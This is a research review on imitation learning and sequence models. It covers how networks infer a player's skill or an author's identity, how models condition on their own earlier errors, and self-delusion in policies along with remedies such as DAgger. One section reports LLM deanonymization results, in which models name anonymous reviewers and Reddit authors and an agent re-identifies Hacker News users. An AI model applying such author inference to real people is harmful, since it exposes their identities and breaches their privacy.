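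Both models are given the players' ratings, so the gains from history measure what it adds beyond a player's general level. Monroe and colleagues suggest that players form plans and reveal weaknesses as they go. Most of the useful information seems to be recent. Otter did only 1.2 points worse when its history was cut from 20 moves to five, and Maia-3 gained nothing from going back further than seven positions. An estimate of skill should keep improving as a game goes on, whereas a plan shows in the last few moves, so these models probably use history mainly to follow what a player is currently doing. A longer history should help more in a model that isn't given ratings.

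*Mixture of Masters* (2026), a study of chess language models that predict moves from the text of the game, makes the claim closest to Karvonen's. It reports that the models are more likely to play poorly after weak or implausible moves and accurately after strong ones. The mixture formula predicts an effect in this direction. But worse moves usually also lead to a different board position, so the observation doesn't separate the effect of the move history from the effect of the position.

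General-purpose language models seem less sensitive, at least to whether they receive a history of earlier moves. *ChessArena* (2025) tested such models at chess with and without this history, and the performance measures differed by only 1 to 5 percent. The test didn't compare good histories with bad ones, so bad histories could still have an effect.

### Whether ability survives novice imitation

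A network that plays like a novice may no longer compute what it needs to find good moves, or it may still compute this but output a novice's move anyway. In the second case, the right intervention could restore strong play without new training.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studies Maia-2, which takes skill level as an input, in 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above, so it doesn't need to infer the player's skill. The researchers could therefore give the same weights the same position at every skill level and compare the model's internal computations.

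Researchers assembled more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest skill setting but, once the setting is high enough for it to find the best move, keeps finding it at every higher setting. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. They also defined 172 chess concepts that a program can check exactly, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, and trained linear probes to detect each one from the network's activations.

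The probes were about 96 percent accurate on average at every skill level. For a typical concept, accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between levels. Probes trained at one level also worked well at the others, so the network encodes these concepts in much the same way whether it is imitating a weak player or a strong one. When Maia-2 leaves a piece hanging at the lowest skill setting, it usually still encodes that the piece is under threat.

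Next, the researchers tried to get better moves out of the same activations. They froze everything except the output layer, which converts the final activations into a score for each move and holds 8.2 percent of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts, they retrained a separate copy of this layer to choose the best move. On positions not used in training, the model at settings below 1200 then chose the best move 82.8 percent of the time, up from 14.4 percent. The output layer can only reweight the numbers it receives, so the frozen activations must already have contained enough information to pick out most of the best moves.

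To test whether the retrained layer had only learned corrections specific to low-skill activations, the researchers trained it using only activations from the highest skill setting and then applied it at the lowest. The share of best moves still reached 80.0 percent. In another experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and strengthened internal features associated with the relevant concept. This raised the share to 42.7 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for randomly chosen features.

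The jump from 14.4 to 82.8 percent exaggerates how much ability is hidden in general, because the researchers used only positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest setting and right at the highest. The starting figure was therefore bound to be low, and the set excludes positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every setting.

Retraining also gave the output layer the right answers as targets, and each copy had to handle only positions involving one known concept. On positions involving other concepts, the copies did worse on average than the original layer at all but the lowest skill settings. So the researchers showed that, for a given kind of problem, a simple readout can recover the strong move from activations that normally produce the weak one, but they did not find a general way to turn a simulated novice into an expert. The 172 concepts are also facts about the present board. The result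 may not extend to looking several moves ahead, which Jiao and colleagues leave to future work.

There is some evidence that a higher rating changes the model's internal computation. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied a Maia-3 model with 23 million parameters. Its eight layers contain 128 attention heads, components that pass information between squares. Litman removed the heads one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's score for a fork, here a move that attacks the king and queen at once. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that affected this score increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece making the fork. One head near the start contributed about the same amount across this range, while two deeper heads became four to eight times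 more influential for knight forks.

This partly fits with *Playing Dumb*. At a low rating, the model keeps relying on its early analysis of the board, and the later, more specialized heads have less influence on the move. But removing a head measures only its effect on the final score, so it can't show whether the deeper heads still detect forks at low ratings without affecting the output, or have stopped detecting them. As the rating rose, moves that lose a piece also came to depend on heads 0.2 to 0.3 layers deeper, so part of the shift is unrelated to finding good moves.

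Both studies concern models that receive a rating as input. A network that infers from the game history that a player is a novice might work differently, and Karvonen's skill vector is the best available evidence on that case. After the random starts, adding the vector restored half of the win rate that the larger network had lost, so the network still had at least some of its ability.

### Stronger than the players it learned from

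A network can also play better than its demonstrators without identifying a strong one among them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the text of Lichess games by players rated below a cap, again without including the ratings. They then varied the temperature, which controls how a program draws moves from the predicted probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program follows the probabilities exactly, and near zero it almost always plays the most probable move. Near zero, the networks with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500. Their data contained no 1500-rated players, so the gain must come from pooling many players' choices. Weak players make different mistakes, and if more of them choose the good move than any particular bad one, always taking the most popular move works like a majority vote. In the expert-and-novice game, the same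 setting would eliminate errors entirely, because even the novice plays correctly 80 percent of the time. The network with a cap of 1500 did not surpass its demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its data, since players' choices in common positions agreed more as the cap rose. Voting also can't remove a mistake that most of the players share.

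## Language models that infer authors and continue their own errors

Chess players differ mainly in skill, but writers also differ in what they believe, want and know, so a network that predicts text has more to infer about the person behind it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses the example of a text that begins to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To predict a plausible next sentence, a model has to infer some of what else such an author would believe, even though the belief that rutabagas are sentient is false and rare in the training data.

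Andreas claims that language models, while predicting the next word, sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. Andreas also claims that these representations affect what the models write, much as a person's intentions affect what the person says. Andreas does not claim that a model as a whole has beliefs. Its training data came from people who disagree with one another, so it can be expected to keep to one view within a document, but there is no reason to expect it to hold the same view on anything across documents.

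Andreas illustrated both claims with a toy experiment on an invented encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions (A), a third believe another set (B), and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31 percent fit an author who believes only A, 33 percent fit an author who believes only B, and 36 percent fit only an author who believes both.

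These shares are close to the thirds in the training data, as the martingale result predicts for a good predictor. If the network had chosen each proposition independently of the earlier ones, few articles would have stayed within A or B for all ten, unless the two sets overlapped a lot. A linear probe at the fifth token (a word or piece of a word) identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. Starting the network from its average activations on articles by A-believers made it write as an A-believer 89 percent of the time. The activations therefore also control what it writes, as Karvonen's skill vector does in chess.

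Evidence from real language models is harder to interpret. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans made up of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 percent of answers were truthful. This rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and included truthful answers to other questions, and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of these prompts gave any facts about the test questions. But the Professor Smith prompt included an explicit description of the person answering as wanting to be truthful, so the model may have followed that description rather than inferring anything from the examples. The conspiracy prompt is better evidence of inference, although a model could also give more false answers simply because it had just been shown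 several.

### Naming the author of a single text

The mixture formula needs the probability that a particular author would have written the text so far. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimated this directly by training a separate small language model on each author's books. With eight authors, each model predicted unseen text by its own author more accurately than text by the others. If all the authors are equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the most probable author is the one whose model has the lowest total log loss on the text. The paper used this method to confirm that the fifteenth *Oz* book, originally attributed to Baum, was by Thompson.

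A large language model has to represent all its authors in one set of weights. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) measured how many authors a model can recognize. They gave a model one text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web access, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people had written for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews and their authors' names had never been public, so the models can't have memorized the answers.

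Among Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.4 percent of the reviews and Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 37.7 percent, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3 percent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4 percent. Fable 5.2 also named the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments. Its accuracy ranged from 2 percent for people who had not posted in the same forum during the previous year to 69 percent for those with more than 500 posts there.

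A model's ability to infer who wrote a text depends heavily on whom it encountered in training. The researchers gave each model only a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and for 76 percent of those by people it rated 3. The chess network that underestimated two elite players was also limited by whom it had encountered in training.

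A model could also name a paper's author just by knowing who works on the topic. To test this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that an AI-text detector had labeled as human-written and asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on each paper's problem. It named one of the paper's authors for 12 percent of the papers when given only five keywords, and for 53 percent when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked directly who wrote it, it named one for 76 percent. However, the full text contains more than style. Among 1,559 published peer reviews, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80 percent of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 17 percent of the rest.

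Style also helps models identify authors. When Argon rewrote a separate set of private reviews to disguise the author's style while keeping the content, the accuracy of Opus 5.5 and Argon fell from about 41 to about 15 percent. On research papers, the same kind of rewriting lowered Opus 5.5's accuracy only from 34.7 to 31.4 percent. A model predicting the next sentence can use either style or subject, because both carry information about what the author will write.

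Models can infer more about a person from a whole account than from a single text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarize Hacker News users' posts and infer traits such as their occupation and interests. After the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers, an agent with web search correctly identified 226 of 338 people and named the wrong person for 25. This suggests that models infer traits accurately enough to single out a person, although the agent also relied on web search, and these people were probably easier to find than most because they had all linked their real identities to their accounts.

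All of these tests ask a model to identify someone, not to continue a text. The models' success shows that the text contains the information and that the models can extract it when asked, but a model may not make the same inference when it is only choosing the next word. Some of the identifications also depend on lengthy reasoning. For Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 38 percent at the highest. For very familiar accounts, accuracy was about 88 percent even at the lowest effort, so the model may recognize those accounts with little reasoning.

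### Writing as the author would

A model can be good at recognizing an author and still be poor at predicting what that author would write next.

Desai and colleagues tested this by giving Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forums they posted in, and asking for two comments in each person's style. They then asked Opus 5.5 to name the author of each imitation. The table gives the number of accounts for which it named the intended person at least once.

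| | Identified from real comments | Not identified from real comments |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as familiar | 74 of 166 (45%) | 9 of 219 (4%) |
| Not rated as familiar | 5 of 31 (16%) | 0 of 149 (0%) |

Being familiar with a name is evidently not enough to write in that person's style. Most attempts failed even for people whom Opus 5.5 both rated as familiar and recognized. The successes may also overstate its ability, because it judged its own imitations. If its idea of someone's style is exaggerated, it could put the exaggeration into the comment and then recognize it.

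Language models' imitations have fared worse with separate judges. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave language models a few samples of an ordinary person's writing and a summary of what to write, then checked the results with two authorship models. It concluded that language models still struggle to imitate everyday authors. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites studies in which human readers failed to detect imitations. But it also cites Zeng and Nini (2026), who found that GPT-4o's imitations did not pass established authorship-verification systems. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

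During a rollout, a language model that recognizes an author but imitates them imperfectly might drift away from that author, as the two-player policy drifted into novice play when it erred too often.

The model might drift toward imitating an AI instead of another person. Desai and colleagues also asked models which company's AI had written a text, and Fable 5.2 answered correctly for 99.8 percent of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. They cite an estimate that AI wrote 31 percent of the tokens in quality-filtered web text from August 2026. A model trained on such data could infer from its own earlier output that an AI is writing, and continue as an AI would. This is a conjecture, since the experiments did not test what the models wrote next.

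### Wrong answers in the history

Mistakes are easier to study than style because a program can check them. In their 2021 paper on Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The gap grew with model size. Programmers who have just written buggy code are more likely than others to write more of it, so a model that predicts code well would behave this way. But code is varied, and a bug can make the next function harder to write regardless of who the author is.

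In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied newer models with a much simpler task. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words an integer between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and outputs the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

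The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest in each family were almost always right on the first turn. If a model's accuracy stayed at p on every turn, its chance of getting through t turns without an error would be pᵗ, which reaches one half at

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would make an error in about half of its runs within 69 turns. The best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, so a constant error rate can't explain the whole decline.

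A model's accuracy might fall over many turns because its input gets longer, since models often do worse with longer inputs, whatever the inputs contain. It might also fall because the input includes the model's earlier errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two effects, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen fraction of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

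The main control is a history with no errors, which has the same layout and number of turns as the others. If accuracy with this history is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, the cause is the length of the input. Any further drop when some of the answers are wrong must come from the errors. Unlike in the random-move chess test, the task stays the same, because the next step is always to look up one number and add it.

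Both a longer history and errors in that history reduced accuracy. When the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, but this loss shrank as models got larger. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the largest models.

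Sinha and colleagues describe self-conditioning as increasing with model size. Part of this may be because larger models start from a higher accuracy on clean histories, so their accuracy has further to fall. The researchers' own explanation, that larger models are better at predicting how a given text continues, is also plausible. If so, the same ability that lets a model learn a task from correct examples in its prompt also leads it to continue a record full of mistakes.

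### Careless author, copied pattern or corrupted total

Self-conditioning looks like novice lock-in, but a language model could produce it in at least three ways. It could infer that the person answering is careless. It could copy the pattern of wrong answers following wrong answers, without representing a person. Or it could do its arithmetic correctly but start from a wrong total.

The scoring rules out a simple version of the last explanation, that starting from a wrong total lowers accuracy by itself. Sinha and colleagues score each update from the previous stated total, right or wrong. If the true total is 47, the history shows 57, and the next word is worth −5, an answer of 52 counts as correct.

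Under this rule, a model that corrected the mistake by answering 42, the true total, would be marked wrong, so some of the apparent errors could be corrections. But corrections are unlikely to explain much of the effect in models that answer immediately. To correct a total, a model has to add up several numbers in one turn. Without written reasoning, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models could not reliably handle even two words at once, and Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 failed beyond about six.

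The experiment does not separate inference about a careless author from pattern copying, because the two give nearly identical predictions for a list of sums. Suppose a predictor treats the answerer as having a fixed error rate, with every rate equally likely beforehand. As with a coin of unknown bias, after 99 answers of which k were wrong, the chance that the next is wrong is (k + 1) / 101. This is about 1 percent after no errors, 26 percent after 25 and 99 percent after 99. One could describe this predictor as judging how careless the answerer is or as continuing the observed frequency of errors.

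The two explanations lead to different predictions when the situation changes. If a model had inferred a careless author, spelling mistakes or wrong answers about geography might also make its sums worse. If it were only copying, errors in one task should have little effect on another. Telling the model that someone else wrote the wrong answers should help more if it had inferred a careless author than if it were copying. Researchers could also train a linear probe to detect careless writing in ordinary text, then check whether the probe's output changes as wrong sums accumulate. Karvonen used a similar probe for chess skill, but Sinha and colleagues measured only the models' answers.

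One of the researchers' side observations shows that models copy the form of their history. When the researchers asked models to reason step by step but left earlier reasoning out of the history, the models soon stopped writing out their reasoning, despite the instruction. Copying can explain this without the models inferring a careless author, but that doesn't mean it also explains the wrong sums.

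### A false count that persists

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) examined the effect of a corrupted value more closely. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of up to 400 records in French, and its own answers stayed in its history. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

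Left alone, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval waited until at least step 100, then raised the count in one of the model's past answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the false number. Between 16 and 20 steps later, its count was still exactly 10 too high, so it was adding one correctly each time.

Those later counts would be correct under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. A false value can persist for a long time without the model becoming careless. One error among about 100 answers is also little evidence of carelessness, since the rule for the coin gives only a 2 percent chance of another error. The result is compatible with inference about the author, but a study that counts every wrong total as a new mistake would exaggerate self-conditioning.

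Serval's experiment can't show why the false count persists. The model may treat its last answer as authoritative, add one to whatever came before, or continue a sequence of numbers. It may also be following its instructions to carry the value forward. A count written by a person is usually evidence that the person counted. A model that relies on its own count in the same way comes close to self-delusion, in which a policy treats its own action as if someone who knew more had chosen it.

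The ledger also shows that errors can increase late in an episode without earlier errors causing them. Mistakes in recognizing duplicates became more frequent after step 200. To check for self-conditioning, Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. The rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 on one computer and from 2 in 2,612 to 5 in 414 on another. The error counts are small, and Serval calls the check exploratory. Some of the late duplicates were also harder to recognize because they had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier. Still, a rising error rate is not enough to diagnose self-conditioning without a comparison with an error-free history.

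Errors can also start without a wrong answer. Inserting a block of irrelevant text before every record made the count fail in all 20 runs, compared with none without it. A history can therefore damage later answers in ways unrelated to how competent its author seems. This doesn't undermine the running-sum result, because the layout there was the same at every error rate.

### What stops the errors from spreading

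Thinking made the largest difference in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. A thinking model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and has usually learned to do so through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of accurate prediction. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier answers in their history was wrong, even when all of them were. After a history of only wrong answers, a perfect predictor of the answerer would almost certainly have given another wrong one, so these models were doing more than predicting how the record would continue.

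The researchers suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to give the right answer instead of the likely one. The chat format also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reason afresh each turn. They report that the models' reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. This is hard to reconcile with the scoring, which would mark a model wrong if it ignored a false last total and worked out the true sum. The models presumably still used the latest total, if not the rest of the record.

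Gemma3 models without this training still became less accurate as errors accumulated, even when prompted to reason step by step. This test is harder to interpret because the models' earlier reasoning has to stay in the history, and it contradicts the final answers if the researchers change only those. The researchers therefore also generated artificial reasoning that contained the errors, and self-conditioning remained.

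The fewer recent turns the researchers kept in the input, the longer Gemma3-12B stayed accurate. This fits both the careless-author and the pattern-copying explanations, since a shorter record contains fewer errors to learn from. Removing old turns works in this task because the latest total contains everything the next step requires. An agent that needs an instruction or a fact from 50 steps earlier can't discard its history so freely, and removing old turns doesn't correct a total that is already wrong.

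Prompting models at each turn to verify the previous total, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, was less successful. Gemma3 models with step-by-step reasoning improved at first, but the checks used so much text that the models reached their length limit sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Taking a majority vote over several answers from Gemma3-12B helped only slightly.

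How much these remedies would help agents depends on how often self-conditioning causes their failures. Sinha and colleagues looked for repeated mistakes in failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimate that about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are judgments from reading the annotations. An agent may also repeat a failed search because it cannot generate a better one, and the researchers could not rerun the failures with clean histories to check whether the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

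A correct external record can help where self-checking fails. In Serval's ledger, stating the true count before every message returned all 20 corrupted runs to that count within two steps. In a harder test, with irrelevant text before every record, 15 of 20 runs had counting errors without reminders, and none did when a correct reminder accompanied each message. Neutral text of the same length did not help, and 19 runs had errors. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 8 returned to the true count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later made errors again. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and a working agent would need an equally reliable source outside its own history.

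## Policies that mistake their own choices for an expert's knowledge

Human demonstrators, too, often have outside information that the records of their behavior leave out. In chess, both players see the whole board, so the main thing missing from the record of a game is who they are. A driving log can also lack facts about the world, such as the radio report that made a driver avoid a closed bridge.

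### The prize and the frog

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega and colleagues reduce this problem to a game with two boxes. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and the two arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A policy learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside.

The policy predicts the expert well. Write θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the box the expert opens. Beforehand, the policy gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

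P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

and the policy correctly predicts a prize. In the records, every opened box contains one.

The simplest case of self-delusion occurs when the policy itself plays. It draws a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and the choice becomes part of its history. The same formula then gives a probability of 1 that this box holds the prize, whichever box it is, but the true probability is still one half.

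The expert's choice is evidence because the location of the prize caused it. The location had no effect on the policy's coin toss. Statisticians mark this difference with the do-operator. Writing do(a) means that something outside the usual chain of causes set the action, so the action carries no evidence about those causes. The probability of the action is then the same for both values of θ and cancels out of Bayes' rule:

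P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = ½

The contents of the box are still evidence of where the prize is. If the policy opens box 1 and finds a frog, the prize must be in box 2. An agent can therefore learn from the effects of an action, but not from the fact that it chose that action.

Using the do-operator requires knowing what causes what. Ortega and colleagues also consider a game in which the player chooses first and that choice determines where the prize goes. In that game, even a choice made by the policy is evidence of where the prize is.

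### The five-armed bandit

Self-delusion does no harm in the box game, because the game ends after one choice. Ortega and colleagues' next example is a multi-armed bandit, a slot machine whose arms pay out at different rates. Theirs has five arms, each equally likely to be the best. The best arm pays out on 75 percent of pulls and the others on 25 percent. The expert knows which arm is best but pulls it only 60 percent of the time, and pulls each of the others 10 percent of the time.

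If the policy treats its own pulls as the expert's, each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm, rather than any other given arm, is best by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies these odds by 3 and a failure divides them by 3, so even a pull that fails doubles them. If the policy instead treats its pulls as interventions, written do(a), it updates only on the payouts and failures.

| What happened | Probability that this arm is best, own pulls as evidence | Same, with do(a) |
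|---|---|---|
| Before any pull | 20% | 20% |
| One pull, payout | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| One pull, no payout | 33.3% | 7.7% |
| Five pulls, no payouts | 88.9% | 0.1% |

Further feedback does not correct the mistake. Suppose the policy has settled on a wrong arm and pulls it 60 percent of the time, the rate at which the expert would pull the best arm. On average, the policy's own pulls add 0.90 per step to the log-odds of the wrong arm against the best one, while the payouts and failures subtract only 0.38. The policy therefore grows more confident in the wrong arm even as that arm keeps failing.

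Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 pulls for each version, labeling the best arm as arm 1. When the policy counted its own pulls as evidence, one run settled on arm 1, one chose arm 2 on 14 pulls, and one chose arm 3 on 19 pulls although it paid out only five times. When its pulls were treated as interventions, written do(a), the policy moved between arms at first, but over the last five pulls of each run it chose arm 1 on 14 of 15 pulls. These runs are only illustrations, and they are more repetitive than the stated probabilities suggest. A policy that pulls its favorite arm 60 percent of the time would pull it at least 19 times in 20 in only about one run in 1,900.

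A trained network makes the same error. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network on this bandit by behavior cloning. They generated new expert data for every update so that a shortage of data could not distort the result. In episodes of 100 pulls, the network's choices closely matched the formula that counts the network's own pulls as evidence. The network predicted the expert well but performed much worse than the expert in its own rollouts.

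The size of the delusion depends on where most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from. As Vuorio and colleagues point out, a policy that counts its own actions as evidence does little harm if the world's responses quickly reveal the truth. The delusion is large when the expert acts predictably and the world responds noisily, or when the hidden fact always affects what the expert does but only occasionally affects what happens next.

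### Who is acting and what is true

The remedy is to stop counting a policy's own actions as evidence. This works when the latent variable is the location of a prize, but it causes errors when the latent variable is the person being imitated. In the expert-and-novice game, the policy keeps erring on 11 percent of moves indefinitely, because it in effect chooses again at random whom to imitate before every move.

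The two cases differ in what determines the latent variable. The prize is already in one of the boxes when the policy chooses, and the choice can't move it. In a rollout, only the policy is playing, and how it plays is all that determines whom it is imitating, much like the version of the box game in which the choice determines where the prize goes. A policy's own actions can therefore rightly determine whom it is imitating, but not what is true of the world.

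Ortega and colleagues do not state this rule, which is an inference from the formulas. They list an expert's intentions and emotional state among the hidden variables, and recommend do(a) for any text a language model has generated itself. Applying this advice to the model that Andreas trained on a toy encyclopedia would make it pick a new author for every proposition, so each article would no longer reflect a single set of beliefs.

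The martingale result for the expert-and-novice game also fails in the bandit, for the same reason. The payouts depend on which arm is actually best, whatever the policy has inferred, so they don't follow the probabilities it uses to update.

### When skill depends on private knowledge

Many experts perform well partly because of what they know, so the two cases overlap. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when there may be ice. A self-driving car without the forecast could wrongly infer from its own speed that the road is clear. But its speed might also be the only evidence of which kind of driver it is imitating, and it can legitimately use its speed to infer that.

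The mixture can also make a policy that lacks information look unskilled. Suppose the expert in the two-player game errs on only 2 percent of moves because she has information that the policy lacks, and the policy errs on 15 percent without that information. This is above the 8.1 percent error rate at which expert play stops sustaining itself, so the policy's mistakes gradually raise the probability it assigns to imitating the novice. It ends up erring on 20 percent of moves, although the missing information alone would lead to only 15 percent.

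In principle, a policy could avoid both errors by keeping the person and the fact apart. Write k for the person and w for the hidden fact, and assume that neither affects the other. The policy would then choose its next action with probability

P(a | h) = Σ P(k | h) × P(w | do(past actions), observations) × P(a | k, w, s)

where the sum runs over every k and w. To update k, the policy would compare each of its past actions with what person k would have done without knowing w. An unlucky guess would then no longer count against the expert, because an expert without the information would have been just as likely to make it. This too is an inference from the formulas, and none of the experiments here tests it.

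*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who the author is, so the model may treat its own guess as good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and build on it in later sentences. Continuing to treat Maxwell as the author is self-delusion, although continuing in a confident tone would be consistent imitation.

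### Latching and early mistakes

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies when self-delusion leads to latching, where a policy repeats a past action because the history makes it look like the expert's choice. The paper compares off-policy and on-policy imitation. Off-policy imitation, which includes behavior cloning, trains only on histories the expert produced. On-policy imitation also trains on histories from the learner's own rollouts.

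The simulations used a five-armed bandit in which a signal after each pull indicates whether the arm was the right one, but is wrong with a fixed probability. This probability and the expert's error rate varied across settings, and each setting ran for 2,000 steps, with results averaged over 100 trials. Each policy's choices were calculated with Bayes' rule rather than by a trained network, either counting the policy's own pulls as evidence (off-policy) or treating them as interventions (on-policy).

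The on-policy version matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The off-policy version did so only in some settings, and a small change in either probability could make it fail. Swamy and colleagues call this sharp change a phase transition. In one failing setting, the policy picked an arm at random and repeated it indefinitely. After 2,000 steps of feedback, it chose correctly only one time in five, the rate expected by chance.

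The log-odds calculation explains why there is a boundary. To leave a wrong arm, the policy needs feedback that subtracts more from the arm's log-odds than its own pulls add. If the expert errs on 40 percent of pulls, this calculation says that the signal may be wrong up to about 14 percent of the time before a wrong arm can sustain itself. If the expert errs on 20 percent, the limit is about 6 percent. A more reliable expert makes each pull stronger evidence, so a policy that imitates this expert has more trouble abandoning a bad first choice. Swamy and colleagues likewise found that the off-policy version succeeded over a wider range of signals when the expert made more errors. (Their exact boundaries may differ, because they added some random pulls.)

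They also proved limits on how far a learner can fall short of the expert, measured as the average loss of reward per step in a very long episode. For on-policy methods in which an expert corrects the learner, the limit is

ε(∞) × H

where ε(∞) is the error that remains late in the episode and H is the most it can cost the expert to recover from one mistake. For behavior cloning, the limit is the sum of the errors at every step. A policy that needs time to discover a hidden fact can't avoid early errors. Their effect on the on-policy limit disappears in a long episode, but they stay in the sum for good.

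An upper limit doesn't prove that cloning will do badly, so Swamy and colleagues add an example in which it does. A learner walks along a cliff and falls off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Its error rate shrinks toward zero, but its chance of still being on the cliff after 99 steps is 1 in 100, and it earns nothing after a fall. The example concerns mistakes that no one can undo, not a hidden fact, and on-policy training would offer little protection there either, because H is enormous.

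A more realistic test used simulated robots. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot must run at a target speed drawn at random for each episode. The expert sees the target, while the learner sees only whether it is running too fast or too slowly. In Ant, a four-legged robot has a target speed that the learner can't see for the first 200 steps. Some learners received only the current state, and others received the last five states and four actions.

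With behavior cloning, adding the history lowered performance on both tasks, although the history contained useful information about the target speed. With DAgger, an on-policy method, adding the history caused no such drop, and the policy's predictions of the expert's actions improved. DAgger's overall advantage is harder to judge, because it received expert answers for about 200 episodes per task on top of the 25 recorded ones. The additional data doesn't affect the comparison between cloning with and without history, but the drop in performance there might have another cause. A running robot's successive movements resemble each other, so a network can learn to copy its last action without inferring anything about a hidden target.

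### Asking the expert again

In a recorded history, the expert knew the hidden fact and chose every action, so the actions are good evidence about it. The way to teach a policy otherwise is to train it on histories in which it chose the actions itself. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, does this in four steps:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
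2. Let the policy act, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy, and return to step 2.

Ortega and colleagues propose a similar procedure, counterfactual teaching. At the start of an episode, only the expert is told the hidden fact. At each step, the policy outputs action probabilities and samples an action from them, which is added to the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training lowers the policy's log loss on that answer, whatever action the policy took.

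The policy did not know the hidden fact when it acted, so its actions in these histories are no evidence of where the prize is or which arm is best. The best predictor of the expert's answers therefore gives those actions no weight. Payouts help predict the answers, so the policy learns to use the payouts. Ortega and colleagues prove that this training produces the policy with do(a), provided the network is flexible enough.

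DAgger was originally a way to handle unfamiliar situations, such as a car drifting toward the edge of the road. That problem disappears if a policy can predict the expert perfectly. But self-delusion remains however large the network and dataset are, because the expert's recorded actions are still good evidence of what the expert knew.

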